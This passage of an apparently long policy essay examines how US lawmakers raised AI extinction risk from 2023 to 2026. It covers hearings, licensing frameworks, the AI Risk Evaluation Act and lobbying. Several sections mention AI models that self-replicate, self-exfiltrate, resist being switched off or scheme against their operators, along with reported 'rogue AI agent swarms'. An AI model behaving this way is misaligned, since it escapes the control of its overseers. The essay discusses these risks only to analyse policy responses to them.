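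According to the U.S. Senate's transcript, Altman had proposed to Kennedy on 16 May "a new agency that licenses any effort" to build AI beyond a certain level of capability. He had told Hirono that existing models did not need a licensing scheme, but Blumenthal and Hawley went further and gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need one.

The idea of licensing could also have come from people other than Altman. Graham had pressed for licences at the same hearing, and Bengio asked for them in July. In June, Murdick told the House Science Committee that the country might need an agency to "license AI software", and CSET, his research centre at Georgetown, connected the framework with that testimony.

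The senators kept the licence, but their framework does not mention extinction or loss of control, the most serious reasons witnesses had given for it. It also cites no experts. Its headings are closer to the priorities Hawley had listed in July, which were workers, children, consumers and national security.

The framework had moved far from the testimony, as its use of the phrase "safety brakes" shows. In July Blumenthal had suggested safety brakes to stop an AI model "spreading like a virus", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. The framework lists them under its heading on consumers and children, and they include "giving notice when A.I. is being used to make decisions" and a right to human review. These measures would help someone refused a loan by a bank's software, but they would not stop a program from copying itself.

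Blumenthal's office announced the framework in its weekly newsletter, *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), which named Altman and Amodei as earlier witnesses but not Bengio or Russell. Blumenthal said he wanted to build a coalition for legislation, and the support of two company heads may have seemed more useful for that than the fears of two professors.

### "Science fiction, not reality"

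Blumenthal and Hawley presented the framework at a hearing on 12 September, the day before the first forum. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. In his opening statement, he recalled asking Altman about his greatest fear, but he repeated his own instead of reporting Altman's answer: "my nightmare is the massive unemployment that could be created." Seven weeks earlier, he had named extinction as a danger.

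William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, then dismissed the larger danger, telling the senators that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality". He argued that AI was software, limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it could produce, so people would always decide how much power to give it.

Dally's employer, Nvidia, sold the chips that AI companies needed. His argument overlooks the possibility that people could give up control gradually, as Bengio later warned at the December forum. It also assumes that a system will stay within the limits its developers set, which Bengio and Russell doubted.

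Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, used the same phrase more cautiously. He wanted to ensure that the threats people feared "remain part of science fiction and don't become a new reality". He also returned to the original meaning of "safety brakes". If a company used AI to run an electrical grid or a water supply, he wanted something like a household circuit breaker, which cuts off the current when something goes wrong. He praised the framework and supported licences for advanced models.

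### Romney's framework and its four threats

On 16 April 2024, four other senators sent the hosts of the AI Insight Forums a proposal on catastrophic AI risk. They were Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, called the proposal the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI.

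The text is in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a policy database entry that wrongly lists the proposal as enacted. The proposal would have applied only to future models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Matheny had suggested the same figure to the House Science Committee.

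The controls would have begun before anyone trained such a model. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would check who their customers were and report big purchases. Developers would notify the government before training, protect their models from theft, and get a licence before release. The licence might let anyone download a low-risk model but limit a more dangerous one to vetted customers. This was a possible compromise in the dispute over open models, since openness would depend on what each model could do.

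But the examiners "would only consider" safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A company could have received a licence for a model that resisted being switched off, unless the examiners counted that as a cyber threat. The senators left some room to change their minds by asking the oversight body to report new risks to Congress.

Romney himself said that AI brought "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large", and that the safeguards were meant to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors" from misusing it. The announcement attributed its claim about weapons to unnamed "experts from across the U.S. government, industry, and academia". Their warning was about a catastrophe that people would cause deliberately.

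*Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), from Bourgon's organisation, MIRI, welcomed the proposal but urged the senators to extend it to autonomous systems that people might fail to control. Such a system could cause a catastrophe even if the people using it meant well. In its detailed comments, MIRI (2024) referred the senators to Bourgon's statement for the December forum.

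In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which was based on the framework. It lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate.

### The working group's roadmap

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published their roadmap in May 2024, five months after the last forum. It advised Senate committees and required nothing of companies. The four senators asked committees to define AGI with experts' help, then work out how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, before settling on a policy. Schumer had asked his forum guests much the same question in December.

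The Future of Life Institute worried that leaving policy to the committees could delay substantial legislation "until it is too late for effective policy intervention". It wanted the most advanced systems to be licensed, audited and tested before release, and monitored afterwards. The hosts' reason for this approach was practical, since Rounds had said committees would work harder on ideas they could treat as their own, but a committee that did not want to act could ignore the advice.

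### Hawley and Blumenthal name "existential threats"

Blumenthal continued to rely on experts. He opened a September 2024 hearing with AI insiders by calling them "experts of conscience and conviction", according to Tech Policy Press.

Some of the industry's earlier support for regulation had meanwhile weakened. In May 2025 Smith, who had endorsed licences in 2023, joined Altman in urging senators to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*).

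Hawley and Blumenthal nevertheless introduced a bill in September 2025 with much stronger language than their framework. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy test systems that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over their code, training data and models. Anyone who released such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

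The department would assess whether AI systems might "exceed human oversight or operational control, or pose existential threats to humanity". If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization". The sponsors defined superintelligence partly by its potential to change itself in ways that could escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

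Two years earlier, Hawley had told Bengio and Russell that the "true nightmare" was a few corporations with too much power. He could sponsor this bill without giving up that view, because the "adverse AI incidents" that the department would study include serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, as well as loss of control and AI that schemes against its operators. When he introduced the bill, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) described its subject as national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Hawley said the risks of the technology "continue to grow unchecked and underreported".

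The bill cites no expert, but that is weak evidence of its sponsors' confidence, because they do not need to quote anyone to justify its clauses. On existential threats, the two senators mostly asked the department to find out whether AI could kill everyone, without claiming that it probably would. That was more than any senator had asked the witnesses in May or July 2023.

The bill's definitions have weaknesses. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", so an ordinary software fault could count alongside an AI that disables its off switch. The computing threshold may also become outdated. Amodei had testified that training algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a company that needed slightly more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations one year could build an equally capable model with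 about half as many the next, and avoid the tests. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it.

### Self-replication, from Altman's answer to section 5

The Act also adopts Altman's proposal, made to Kennedy at the May 2023 hearing, to test whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". Russell, Amodei and Blumenthal raised self-replication again in July.

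Blumenthal and Hawley asked only for "pre-deployment testing" in the framework they published six weeks later, and did not mention self-replication. Romney and his colleagues did not include it either. But section 5 of the 2025 bill requires the energy secretary to report to Congress on test results, including "self-replication capabilities, scheming behaviors, autonomous decisionmaking".

That clause may not come directly from Altman's suggestion. Tests for self-replication were no longer new by 2025, and Kennedy, who had prompted the suggestion, did not introduce the bill. But both sponsors had heard the idea from witnesses, since Blumenthal chaired both hearings and Hawley sat beside him.

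The bill is also much weaker than Altman's suggestion of tests that "a model has to pass before it can be deployed". It requires a developer to take part in the programme and provide the information the department asks for, but it doesn't require the developer's system to pass. A company could lawfully release a model after learning that it was able to copy itself to other computers and receiving the department's report.

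The ban also applies only when a developer gives people outside the company access to a system. A model that can escape might do so while its developer is still training or testing it. The obligation to take part can begin with a training run, so the department might discover the danger in time, but the bill does not let it stop the training.

Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing proposal also became weaker, even as they grew more willing to name the danger. In 2023 they proposed licensing outright. In 2025 they asked the energy secretary to recommend "licensing requirements", along with other standards, within 360 days of the bill becoming law.

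### The bills in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Hawley introduced it, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists no later action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote.

They wrote that recent attacks on public websites by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about whether such agents could seriously damage the country's cyber infrastructure, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Both were among the main questioners of 2023, and here they spoke for themselves, citing a series of incidents rather than an expert's opinion. The statement concerns AI that acts outside human control, but the harm they described would be catastrophic at most,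 short of extinction.

In the preceding week, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. Solender wrote that these "doomsday warnings" had revived older proposals by members of both parties.

Lieu had signed the extinction statement but did not mention extinction at the June 2023 hearing. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, later promoted a bill that would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person could operate. Russell had asked senators for a kill switch three years earlier, although Lieu may have found the idea elsewhere. Lieu also privately suggested that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House.

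Obernolte was championing the Frontier Act, a broad bill to regulate AI, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In 2023 he had objected to talk of "trustworthy" AI because AI was "just a piece of software". But he had also agreed that lawmakers could measure whether software was predictable and safe, so his support for regulation was consistent with his earlier position.

These proposals competed with many others. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Senators from both parties were also preparing another safety bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a Senate draft that would give the government that power, which Hawley and Blumenthal's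 bill lacked, but would also override state AI laws.

President Trump opposed the whole effort and wrote on 14 September that "AI taking over the World" was a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling American innovation and signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election.

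## Did citing experts make the question safe to ask?

Members of Congress raised human extinction several times in 2023, often credited the idea to eminent scientists or company heads, and met little open ridicule at their hearings. If the experts made the question safe to ask, members would have kept quiet or been laughed at if Hinton, Bengio and Altman had said nothing.

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the experts, but three things should be true if the claim is right:

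- Members should credit experts more often for stronger claims than for weaker ones.
- Members who speak without experts should hold back or meet ridicule.
- Members should keep asking only while the experts keep their standing.

### Stronger claims and weaker ones

A senator doesn't need to cite an expert to say that AI might spread false rumours about an election. Expert backing is most useful when a claim sounds outlandish, so we would expect senators to cite experts more often when the dangers they describe are greater.

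The table counts members' warnings at six hearings in 2023, in a speech Sherman gave to the House that April, and at the December forum. If a member credits experts and also makes the claim personally in the same passage, that passage counts in both columns.

| Danger named | Attributed warnings | Own-voice statements |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or existential risk | 2 | 3 |
| A vaguer or smaller danger from advanced AI | 6 | 2 |

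Members attributed two of the five gravest warnings to experts, and six of the eight others. This is the opposite of what we would expect if citing experts made the question safe to ask. The three grave warnings that members gave in their own voices were Sherman's speech, Blumenthal's remark in July that the dangers were "not just extinction", and Schumer's closing point in December about existential risk.

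However, thirteen entries are too few to settle anything, and seven of them are Blumenthal's. Some could also be classified differently. Lofgren, for example, is in the lower row because the "existential risks" she spoke of were to the nature of society. Moving her to the upper row would make the attributed shares three of six and five of seven. The count also leaves out Hawley's comparison with the atom bomb and Schumer's passing uses of "doomsday", whose meaning is unclear.

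The order of the statements supports the claim better. Blumenthal in July and Schumer in December both cited experts first and spoke for themselves later the same day. They may have needed the experts only to raise the subject. But Sherman and Rubio spoke for themselves without citing experts first.

### Sherman and Murphy

On 28 April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, Sherman told the House that a self-aware and ambitious AI would carry risks "beyond the apocalypse to the human race". In *Issues of the Day* (Sherman, 2023), he mentioned the call by Musk and Wozniak for a six-month delay only to say that it would achieve little. Two MIT professors had briefed House members that week, one of them Mądry, who later spoke for OpenAI at the December forum. Sherman used their briefing to explain why ChatGPT resembled a parrot. He expected the real danger after 2050, and wanted a tenth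 of all spending on AI research to go to preventing and detecting self-awareness, will and ambition in machines.

He urged his colleagues not to build Skynet, the computer that destroys most of humanity in the *Terminator* films. Nine days earlier, Peters had told a Senate hearing that he was not "a robot apocalypse guy".

Sherman is an unusual case because he had long been interested in the subject. According to a note in the Congressional Record (2008), he first spoke about it in the House on 17 May 2000. In *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, Sherman (2007) told a health technology conference that people might be creating a "successor species". His example is therefore weak evidence of how a typical member weighs the risk of embarrassment.

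Representative Brad Sherman was ridiculed for a forecast about AI long before ChatGPT. He had told the House Science Committee that a supercomputer might exceed human intelligence in about 25 years. *Brad Sherman*, an article on the political humour site Wonkette, joked that if he wanted robots without self-awareness, ambition or intelligence, he should get them elected to Congress. Sherman had based his forecast on "the opinions of experts", so citing experts did not protect him from ridicule. Naming a Turing Award winner might have worked better than citing experts in general. The joke did not end his career, as he was still in the House in 2023.

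Murphy fits the second prediction better. He cited nobody when he wrote that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry, and AI researchers rebuked him. But one of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House adviser, made a broader complaint to VentureBeat, saying that people should deal with existing harms before worrying about "a hypothetical that might be coming". His example was the automated system that led to audits of Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white ones. Quoting Hinton would hardly have satisfied him. In October he dismissed a network of researchers and funders worried about catastrophe as promoting "speculative science fiction", according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

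Murphy kept talking about AI. TIME (2025) listed him among the influential people in the field and called him a rising star in his party. By then he spoke mainly about lost jobs, an issue he expected to be "good politics" for whichever party took it more seriously. The 2023 rebuke may have nudged him towards that subject, but the prospect of votes is enough to explain why he chose it.

Peters and Issa both distanced themselves from the killer-robot scenario before anyone had accused them of believing it, which is better evidence that members feared ridicule. McCormick's *Terminator* joke also suggests this. Some members did have this fear, but Sherman could speak without citing experts, and he had also been mocked when he cited them.

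### When members went quiet

Some members became more guarded after 2023, even though the experts kept their standing and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in October 2024. If the experts' authority kept members talking, members should have talked at least as much as before.

A forum post, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, quotes a second Politico report, from 2024, about a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. The lobbyists argued that AI was a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. These arguments gave lawmakers other things to worry about but did not discredit Hinton. Politico reported that key lawmakers had already dropped some of their more worried rhetoric. Obernolte, who had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, said his colleagues had become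 "much more realistic" and that the possible harms did not include "an army of evil robots".

Members became more outspoken again in 2025. At a House hearing that June on competition with China, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told a witness that his testimony "makes clear" that artificial superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. Like Blumenthal two years earlier, she attributed the warning to someone else. At the same hearing Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said in his own voice that nobody should release AI "until we know it's safe". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said such awareness would have been unthinkable a few months before.

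In September 2026 critics attacked the experts' motives. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for "fear marketing" before the company sold shares to the public. Concern in Congress still grew, but LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, connects that concern with recent cyber incidents, so members were no longer relying only on the experts' warnings.

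The third prediction is therefore largely untested. Members' willingness to speak rose and fell with lobbying and events, while Hinton and Bengio kept their reputations throughout.

### What members and aides have said

Members of Congress have said little in public about whether the experts made them bolder. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, came closest in a remark quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). "As long as there are really thoughtful people, like Dr. Hinton," who worry about the end of humanity, he said, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that." Beyer openly gave the experts' worry as his reason for paying attention to the risk, and added that even a one-in-1,000 chance deserved attention.

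Romney said in September 2023 that testimony by RAND scientist Jeff Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to Politico. The word "underscored" suggests he was already afraid.

Beyer and Romney were explaining why they believed in the danger, not why they felt able to mention it. A member who trusts Hinton may speak up because Hinton persuaded them, without ever having feared ridicule. Readers can't tell from a transcript whether an expert changed a member's mind or made the member feel safe to speak.

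*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a published conversation between the writers Orpheus and hath, gives the fullest account from inside congressional offices. Orpheus, the pseudonym of a researcher and advocate who had helped draft the extinction statement, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus had feared that aides would answer "ha! Extinction risks? That sounds like sci-fi", but found most of them busy, curious and grateful for someone who could explain what a language model was. Some said they were already worried about machines like Skynet.

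The meetings began before the extinction statement was published and continued afterward. Orpheus cited the statement once it was public, but does not compare the earlier and later meetings, which could have shown whether it made aides more receptive. Orpheus reports general openness throughout. Aides are polite to visitors, as Orpheus points out, and loss of control was rarely the main point of the pitch. Still, the account suggests that the giggle factor was weaker among staff, at least in private, than an experienced campaigner had expected.

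### A British comparison

Leticia García Martínez, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, saw more hesitation in Britain. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she briefed 126 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies and asked them to support a text that mentions extinction in its first sentence. Staff and MPs who saw an early version told her nobody would sign anything containing that word, but more than 100 parliamentarians eventually signed it.

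In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) says she expected parliamentarians to ask "How so?" if she simply told them that AI could cause extinction. As a campaigner, she had little authority to answer, so she quoted the extinction statement and handed them the list of signatories. They scanned the list, and some remarked that even Bill Gates was on it. About one in three of those she met in the first months agreed to take a public position.

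This is the clearest description of experts' names making the question safer for politicians to ask, but it comes from a campaigner recalling her own successes. It doesn't show how much the names contributed, because she had no comparison group of parliamentarians who received a version without them.

Her later account also suggests that politicians can get cover from their colleagues. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because they saw more risk in taking a stance. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the campaign spread by itself. By then a nervous MP could point to fellow MPs as well as Nobel laureates, whereas a US senator in 2023 had few such colleagues to cite.

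### Counting what Congress says

Few researchers have counted how members talk about the danger. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used Bloomberg Government figures on mentions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in congressional documents. In the Congress of 2019 and 2020, the terms appeared in 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 Congressional Research Service papers, more than three times the previous Congress's total. The count does not separate fears of catastrophe from other subjects, such as grants for medical software.

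*What Washington says about AGI*, a forum post, describes a more recent project that looked directly at members' views of the danger, at a cost of about $300. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every current member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China.

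Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members. Only about 20 members took AGI seriously, with no obvious split between the parties. Several of them worried mainly about losing a race to China. Most members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats. The author checked many quotations against their sources and found them largely accurate, but warned that the scores were noisy and the summaries were subjective.

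The project did not record whether members credited experts, but the quotations it published give a rough idea. The two with the plainest language about human survival, from Beyer and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, both cite experts. Wasserman Schultz said that people who helped create the technology call it "an existential threat to humanity", and added, "We might want to listen." But Lieu said, without attributing the claim to anyone, that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Sanders said that the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people might have thought. He acknowledged that the idea had once sounded ridiculous but did not say what had changed.

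One author chose these few quotations, and most date from after 2023. A proper test would collect every passage on the subject, have several people classify each one as attributed to someone else or stated in the speaker's own voice, and compare the months before and after 30 May 2023.

### Other reasons to ask in 2023

ChatGPT may have prompted the senators' questions more than the experts did. Members had been discussing AI more and more for years, but ChatGPT let them type a question and get an answer in fluent English, which made a thinking machine much easier to imagine. Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat that ChatGPT had brought a "democratization of fear". Lieu published his essay about being freaked out by AI in January 2023, before any of that spring's three warnings. Rapid progress in AI had also alarmed Hinton and Bengio, so it may have caused both the experts' warnings and the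 senators' questions.

Blumenthal had also heard from many worried voters before the July hearing, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*. Repeating voters' fears is an ordinary part of a senator's job. García Martínez brought opinion polls and newspaper articles to her British meetings because politicians are more attentive to subjects their constituents care about.

Public fear depended partly on the experts, whose warnings had been on front pages for weeks. Extinction also may not be the harm that moves voters most. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial from March 2026, in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100. A senator looking for votes in 2023 would probably have won more by talking about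 jobs or children.

Many members also regretted leaving social media alone. On the morning of the May hearing, Blumenthal told a radio interviewer that "we shouldn't repeat the mistakes of Section 230", the liability shield for websites (KTTZ, 2023). Hawley and Warner made similar arguments. This regret explains why senators held hearings on a technology that most of the public had known about for only months, and why they asked so much about elections, liability and company power.

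Finally, the companies asked for rules. Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical", and The Washington Times (2023) reported that Microsoft also supported new regulation. When a company head asks for a licensing agency, a senator from either party can discuss one without seeming hostile to business. But the companies gave the danger as one reason for regulation, and Altman was one of the experts whom senators quoted, so this explanation overlaps with the explanation that citing experts made the question safe to ask.

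Together these four explain most of what happened in 2023, including why members took up AI at all, but they explain less well why a senator used the word "extinction". No one said it aloud at the May hearing. Two weeks later, a statement signed by several hundred experts put it in headlines around the world, and in July Blumenthal said it twice, the first time while crediting experts. The statement is probably where he got the word, though this effect was modest and limited to one senator at that hearing.

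### Company heads and their interests

If members rely on experts, it matters whether those experts deserve their trust. An opinion writer in the magazine Undark asked "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that warning about a hypothetical catastrophe demands much less of AI companies than fixing the harms their products already do. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw a related danger in the senators' friendly treatment of Altman, who had held a private dinner with lawmakers. In the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, she said that executives encouraged the idea that AI was too difficult for Congress to understand, which moved accountability "into the hands of the industry that is benefiting".

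García Martínez sometimes hears this objection and considers it fair. She replies that Bengio and Hinton give the same warning without running AI companies, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were ready to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, conceded part of the objection in 2026. He said that developers who believe their technology could cause human extinction keep building it because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and fear of less responsible rivals, Common Dreams reported. If he is right, developers can sincerely believe the warning and still have a business motive.

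Self-interest is also a poor guide to who is right, because reassurance helps sell AI too. Nvidia sells AI chips, and its chief scientist told senators that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that almost every version of the companies' message sounded suspicious. A member of Congress can still judge the warning separately from the proposed remedy. Altman's interest in selling AI does not show that the danger is false, but it is a good reason to ask who would gain from a licence.

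### Who paid the advisers

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has long worried that AI could threaten human survival. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create with a grant of nearly $3 million.

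Heinrich, Rounds and Young, three of the four hosts of the AI Insight Forums, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. It had given more than $15 million that spring to Matheny's RAND and $97 million over several years to Murdick's research centre at Georgetown. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

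Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who had attended the first forum, feared that the licensing these experts favoured would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme had no policy goals, did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not assign them to particular offices. In a 2022 planning document, Horizon had said that it would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that strict rules on the most advanced models would burden rich companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices both said that the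 senators made their own decisions, but Blumenthal's would not say whether his fellow was working on licences.

Lazzaro (2023) overstated the case in Fortune by writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. Politico found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website, and federal law lets nonprofits pay for such posts. The more serious problem is that a senator who heard similar warnings from a think tank, a nonprofit's public statement and an aide might have counted them as three independent sources, when one funder had supported all of them.

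The money can't explain everything. It doesn't explain Hinton's change of mind, and Matheny and Murdick both testified at the June House hearing, where members asked almost nothing about human survival. The other side also had money. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. The reasonable remedy is disclosure, so that members know who pays the aides who draft their questions.

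### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would give AI "one shot" and then lose interest, and that if members used it on extinction, they would neglect people AI was already hurting. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) similarly recommended dealing with more urgent harms first, because researchers have limited resources.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings distract the public from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about its benefits. The catastrophic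 headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. In every group, present harms worried people more than catastrophe did.

Hoes was not promoting the extinction warning. She summarised the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but accepts the finding.

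The experiments measured what people worry about after reading headlines. People can worry about several risks at once, but a senator who has five minutes for questions and spends some of them on extinction has less time to ask about bias. Still, the 2023 hearings give little sign that extinction took much time from bias or elections. At the four hearings for which lines of questioning can be counted, in April, May, June and July, about nine of 105 concerned extinction, AGI, self-improving AI or a pause.

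### Experts on both sides

A senator who wanted to dismiss the danger could also quote a distinguished scientist, such as LeCun or Ng, or repeat Omaar's comparison with the old scare about a particle accelerator. Citing an expert therefore protects members whatever their view, and they can choose an expert who agrees with them.

One reply is that disagreement among experts is a reason to ask. When two Turing Award winners think a technology might kill everyone and a third does not, a legislator can reasonably want to hear why, as a patient would if only one of three surgeons called an operation safe. Similarly, Beyer's remark about one chance in 1,000 lets him take the danger seriously without deciding that Hinton is right.

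The reply justifies asking the question but doesn't help answer it. To get further, members would have had to ask what evidence divided the experts and what would change their minds, but none did at the hearings in May and July.

### Asking, believing and acting

Asking a question commits a politician to very little. Stating a belief commits them to more, and sponsoring a law can lose them money, allies and elections. Citing experts could help a politician ask whether AI might cause extinction, yet be nearly useless to one sponsoring a law.

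Orpheus found that many congressional staff seemed sincerely concerned about extinction but had no plans to work on it and did not expect their member to. They were glad someone else was thinking about it. Roughly one office in ten was considering introducing an AI bill or helping to lead someone else's. Orpheus met only about four aides who both cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to advance a bill. Several asked for draft legislation, which the extinction statement could not provide. A British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez with much the same request: "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

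Lieu had already gone further than asking about extinction by signing the extinction statement. In the 2024 Politico report, he said of the most advanced models, "Okay, maybe we should be scared." But as a legislator he could not support a law without knowing which specific harm it would prevent, and a list of eminent names doesn't identify that harm.

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, went furthest towards acting. In September 2026 he renewed his demand for a pause and announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, becoming the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He still relied on experts, saying that "the very people building this technology" accepted that it might endanger humanity's future, Common Dreams reported.
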